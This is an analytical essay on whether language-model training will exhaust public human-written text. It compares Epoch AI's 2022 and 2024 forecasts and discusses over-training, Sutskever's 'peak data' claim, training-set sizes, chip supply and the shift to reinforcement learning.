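In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. Epoch AI had estimated in 2022 that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, and had expected the largest training set to reach that size in 2024. Its forecast of dataset growth was good, but passing the estimated limit had no visible effect. A year later Meta and Alibaba passed even the high end of the estimate, 17 trillion words, with training sets of 30 and 36 trillion tokens.

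Epoch AI had raised its estimate by then. In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) forecast in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that training sets would match the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes only text good enough to train on, and counts the extra value of using it more than once.

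### The two forecasts compared

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | words | tokens, at about 0.8 words each |
| Good text | books, papers and code, plus web text in the proportions of existing collections | also the much larger amount of web text that passes careful filtering |
| Amount, each token used once | 9 trillion words, about 11 trillion tokens | about five times as much |
| Allowance for repetition | none | multiplies the stock by 2 to 5 |
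| Stock used for the dates | 4.6 to 17 trillion words | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens |
| Demand | past growth and projected compute, kept separate | the same two methods, combined |
| Over-training | not considered | brings the date forward |
| Central date | 2024 | 2028 |

The change of unit makes the stock of text look a quarter larger but doesn't change any forecast date. The change in what counted as good text mattered much more. By 2024 other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages alone could train a better model than curated books and papers, and the web has far more text than any library.

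To estimate how many web pages Google indexes, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, from very common to rare, and measured the share of pages in a large sample that contain each one. They then searched Google for each word and recorded the number of results. If a word appears in one page in a thousand and the search returns 200 million results, the index holds about 200 billion pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. By comparison, Common Crawl has 75 billion distinct addresses.

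The method assumes that the sample resembles Google's index, but it is doubtful that the two have the same mix of languages. About 45 per cent of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but another survey put the share for the whole web at 20 per cent. The forecasters calculated that using the lower share would raise the total by a factor of at most 2.25.

They were also surprised to find that Google's index had fluctuated around a stable size for years. In 2022 they had assumed that the stock of all text grew by 7 per cent a year. One possible explanation is that old pages disappear about as fast as people write new ones, since most studies find that between 2 and 16 per cent of links stop working each year. Google may also keep its index at a fixed size to save money. Either way, the stock grows too slowly to matter much compared with the growth in training sets.

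### What moved the date by four years

Villalobos and colleagues gave two causes for the move from 2024 to 2028. They multiplied their old estimate of about 10 trillion tokens by five for filtered web text, then by two to five for repetition. That gives 100 to 250 trillion tokens, so the two changes account for most of the increase to 300 trillion.

They did not say how much of the delay came from each cause, but this can be estimated roughly. A stock 30 times larger lasts four years longer if training sets grow about 2.3-fold a year, the rate Nardo had found for language models published since 2018. At that rate, the fivefold increase for web text accounts for 1.9 years of the delay and the allowance for repetition for between 0.8 and 1.9 years, which leaves between 0.2 and 1.3 years for the rest of the increase. Accepting more of the web therefore delayed the forecast shortage at least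 as much as allowing for repeated training on the same text.

The uncertainty is still large. The top of the interval for the stock is ten times the bottom, and at the same growth rate that difference shifts the date by 2.7 years.

The compute projection kept the Chinchilla rule that text should grow as the square root of compute. The forecasters estimated that 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected developers to reach in 2028. The compute for that much text is 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at exactly 20 tokens per parameter, and 3.9 × 10²⁸ with the corrected constants of the Chinchilla fit. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the lowest of these three figures only about five months before the highest.

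### The effect of over-training on the date

A developer that over-trains its largest models will use up the text sooner. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides a fixed compute budget between training a model and running it for customers. Demand rises as the model improves and falls as the price rises, and the company chooses the model size, amount of text and price that maximize its profit.

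When customer demand was only slightly sensitive to price, the most profitable model was close to compute-optimal. With greater sensitivity, it was trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as a compute-optimal model, and in the most extreme case about a hundred times as many. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio.

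At fixed compute, training on five times as many tokens per parameter requires 2.2 times as much text, and training on a hundred times as many requires ten times as much. This moves the forecast date from 2028 to 2027 in the first case and to 2025 in the second. The paper's conclusion mentions only "one or two years", which leaves out the second case. The forecasters assumed these demand curves rather than measuring them, so the 2025 date illustrates what heavy over-training could do and does not predict what developers would do.

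### After the text is used up

A developer with no more text can still add parameters, which the forecasters called undertraining. They calculated that this could match the gains from at most about two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. The following table repeats the calculation with the corrected Chinchilla constants. It starts from a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens and puts all additional compute into a larger model.

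| Increase in compute, no more text | Increase that would do as well with enough text |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6-fold |
| 100-fold | 19-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 34-fold |
| unlimited | 56-fold |

The first tenfold increase in compute still brings most of its normal benefit, but by the hundredfold increase, four-fifths of the compute is wasted. Villalobos and colleagues expected models to keep improving for some years, ever more slowly, and then to stop. All of this depends on a formula fitted to training runs tens of millions of times smaller, so the gradual decline in benefit is more credible than the exact numbers.

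They also considered text that isn't public. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook might each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), but demand grows so fast that adding both to the web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also be "a grave violation" of users' privacy, and it belongs to competing companies. The estimate for platforms is very rough. The numbers of posts and comments listed for Reddit come to about 5 billion tokens a year, not the 75 billion in the paper, and correcting this would halve the average for all platforms.

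Images and video might add as much as the web does. The forecasters counted each picture, and each second of video, as 30 tokens. This is a compromise between one estimate that a picture holds about three tokens of information and the hundreds of tokens that image models use. At that rate, all the video online comes to about a quadrillion tokens. If the useful part of video is mostly speech, the total would be much lower, because people speak at most four or five tokens a second.

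The paper argued that developers could not keep training on public text alone for another decade, but would probably find other data before it ran out. It considered machine-written text, other kinds of media and more efficient learning the most promising alternatives, although machine-written text had so far reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming.

### From a forecast to "peak data"

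The press again gave more attention to the warning than to the reasons for hope. "There is a serious bottleneck here," Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, told Fortune in June 2024. He added that companies short of data could no longer scale up their models efficiently, a weaker claim than saying progress would stop.

Six months later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, made the best-known claim of a data limit. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 he said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He predicted that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He argued that chips, algorithms and computing clusters would keep improving, but that there was only one internet.

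Earlier forecasts had put the limit in the future, but Sutskever said it had already been reached. Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of text was then about 20 times the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. His claim and the estimate could both be right if a leading laboratory had found most of the remaining text too poor to help, and Sutskever was in a better position than most people to know. But he gave no figures, so nobody could check his claim. His comparison of data to fossil fuel is misleading in the same way as the 24/7 Wall St. article's comparison with oil.

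Later writers have mostly agreed that the growth of training text must end, but have disagreed about whether this matters. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, a 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that exponential growth in training data "can't continue, let alone accelerate". It argues that progress can continue anyway, because better software achieves the same abilities with less compute and less data.

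*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* disagrees, arguing that how well models do in a subject depends on whether good data exists for it. Published papers contain the results of science but rarely the failed experiments, analysis and discussions that led to them. A model can write new mathematics problems and a computer can check the proofs, but checking a claim in laboratory science often requires an experiment. On this view, data is a limit in particular subjects, and another 100 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages would do little to remove it.

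Epoch AI has become more confident that developers will find a way around the shortage. In August 2024 its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chip manufacturing, data and delays within computing clusters, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need about 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the stock that Epoch AI had estimated two months earlier. The shortfall would not be severe, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula a developer with only 300 trillion tokens would waste about a fifth of that compute.

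In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considered models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest then known. It said that finding the data "may be challenging" but that the problem "should be surmountable" with machine-written text and other media. A compute-optimal run of that size would need around 1.3 quadrillion tokens, more than the top of the 2024 interval, so the conclusion depends on these other sources being nearly as useful as human text. Epoch AI states in its review of the year that Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the report.

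### Training sets since 2024

The table lists some of the largest training sets in Epoch AI's records, whose latest entries date from August 2025. The last column compares each set with the 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training set (tokens) | Share of effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
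| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 10% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 5% |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 8% |

Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens, equal to half of the whole stock, for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. This number was probably calculated from training compute rather than counted from text. The model uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, and dividing Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute by six operations for each of these parameters gives about 160 trillion. If so, the listed number also reflects any compute that OpenAI spent on other kinds of training. Epoch AI lists only 23 trillion tokens for a smaller model released on the same day.

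According to Epoch AI, language datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year. If the largest documented set had kept growing at that rate from April 2025, it would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026, near the start of the forecast range. The sets documented after Qwen3's were smaller, but they came from companies with smaller budgets than the leading American laboratories, so they are weak evidence that growth has stopped.

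The training set sizes also overstate how much public human writing developers have used. Llama 4's training data included images as well as text, and token counts don't separate human writing from text generated by earlier models. Even with all of this counted, the largest documented training set is about an eighth of the stock estimated in 2024, and well under half of the lower end of the estimate's interval. Nothing published shows that any developer has used up public text, even if the stock is as small as that lower end.

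### Chips, memory and power

Text limits language models before compute does only if developers can get enough computing power to use all the text. The evidence on the largest training runs points to a shortage of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said that companies had paused the rapid growth of pre-training because they had run out of GPUs, the processors used to train models, and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance.

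For a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, chips were harder to find than text. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000. A run with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4 would take about 800,000 H100 chips for months, more than OpenAI had in total. Under the 20-token rule, the 10²⁷ FLOP run would need only about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the estimated stock.

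Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that pace, a hundredfold increase to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take just under three years. That would be spring 2028, almost exactly the date in the 2024 forecast.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can outpace supply for a time by training for longer or giving one model a larger share of their chips, but not indefinitely. If the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, they would reach the 2024 threshold in the middle of 2030. A shortage of chips would therefore delay the date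 at which text runs out.

Several inputs limit the supply of computing power. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that the main bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, rather than the processors themselves. Power is the next constraint, because training runs on the scale described in *AI in 2030* would need gigawatts of electricity. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle already has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost some $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026 Epoch AI asked in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whether financing would become the bottleneck.

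These findings are about what limits the supply of compute. They do not show how much a leading model would gain from more good text, so they do not rule out a shortage of both.

### From public text to tasks and generated data

Much of the new compute has gone to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This uses a lot of compute but little new public text, since the model generates most of the tokens. If half of a developer's training compute goes to reinforcement learning, the other half needs about 29 per cent less text than the full amount would have needed. With compute growing fivefold a year, the text would then run out five months later.

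OpenAI may have gone much further. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came only from later training. If this is right, the models improved a great deal with no additional pre-training text. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its "pretraining problems", which would suggest a technical difficulty more than a lack of text. But this is an outside account, and a company that had run short of good text would also have turned to reinforcement learning.

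The new method has its own supply problem, because a model needs environments to practise in. These are sets of tasks, often with simulated software, where a program can check whether the model has succeeded. Barber and Denain call environments central to training at the leading laboratories, and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. IEEE Spectrum published the claim that "the bottleneck is not data" but is now the building of realistic environments. The distinction is partly verbal, because environments exist to produce training data. However, companies can pay people to build more environments, whereas they cannot commission another internet's worth of text.

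In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and said they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Two years later it had not reversed. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes the companies' spending on data as dwarfed by the tens of billions they spend on compute. The gap narrows if one counts staff time and the compute used to generate data, which some people guess is around 20 per cent of the total, but by the forecasters' own test, compute was still the greater constraint. The same article reports that sceptics doubt whether models can learn general abilities from generated data, or whether money can remove the obstacles quickly.

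### What developers do not publish

Epoch AI's records contain no training-set size for Claude, Gemini or GPT-5. The question of a data limit matters most for these model families, because their developers have the largest budgets and have had the most reason to search for text. The last training-set size recorded for one of OpenAI's main models is 4.9 trillion tokens, for GPT-4 in 2023.

Even the total number of training tokens would not be enough to show whether a developer had run out of text. One would also need to know how many of the tokens were distinct, how often the developer repeated them, how much of the text came from models, and how much the developer discarded as useless. A developer that trained ten times on all the text it considered good, and could find no more, might report the same total as one that trained once on a tenth of its collection.

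Published figures may lag far behind actual training runs. If the compute used in the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run by October 2026 would have used between 3 and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A compute-optimal model trained with that much compute needs about 110 trillion tokens, which is three times the largest documented training set and slightly more than the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the entire effective stock of text. Only the companies know whether anyone has trained such a model, and on what text.
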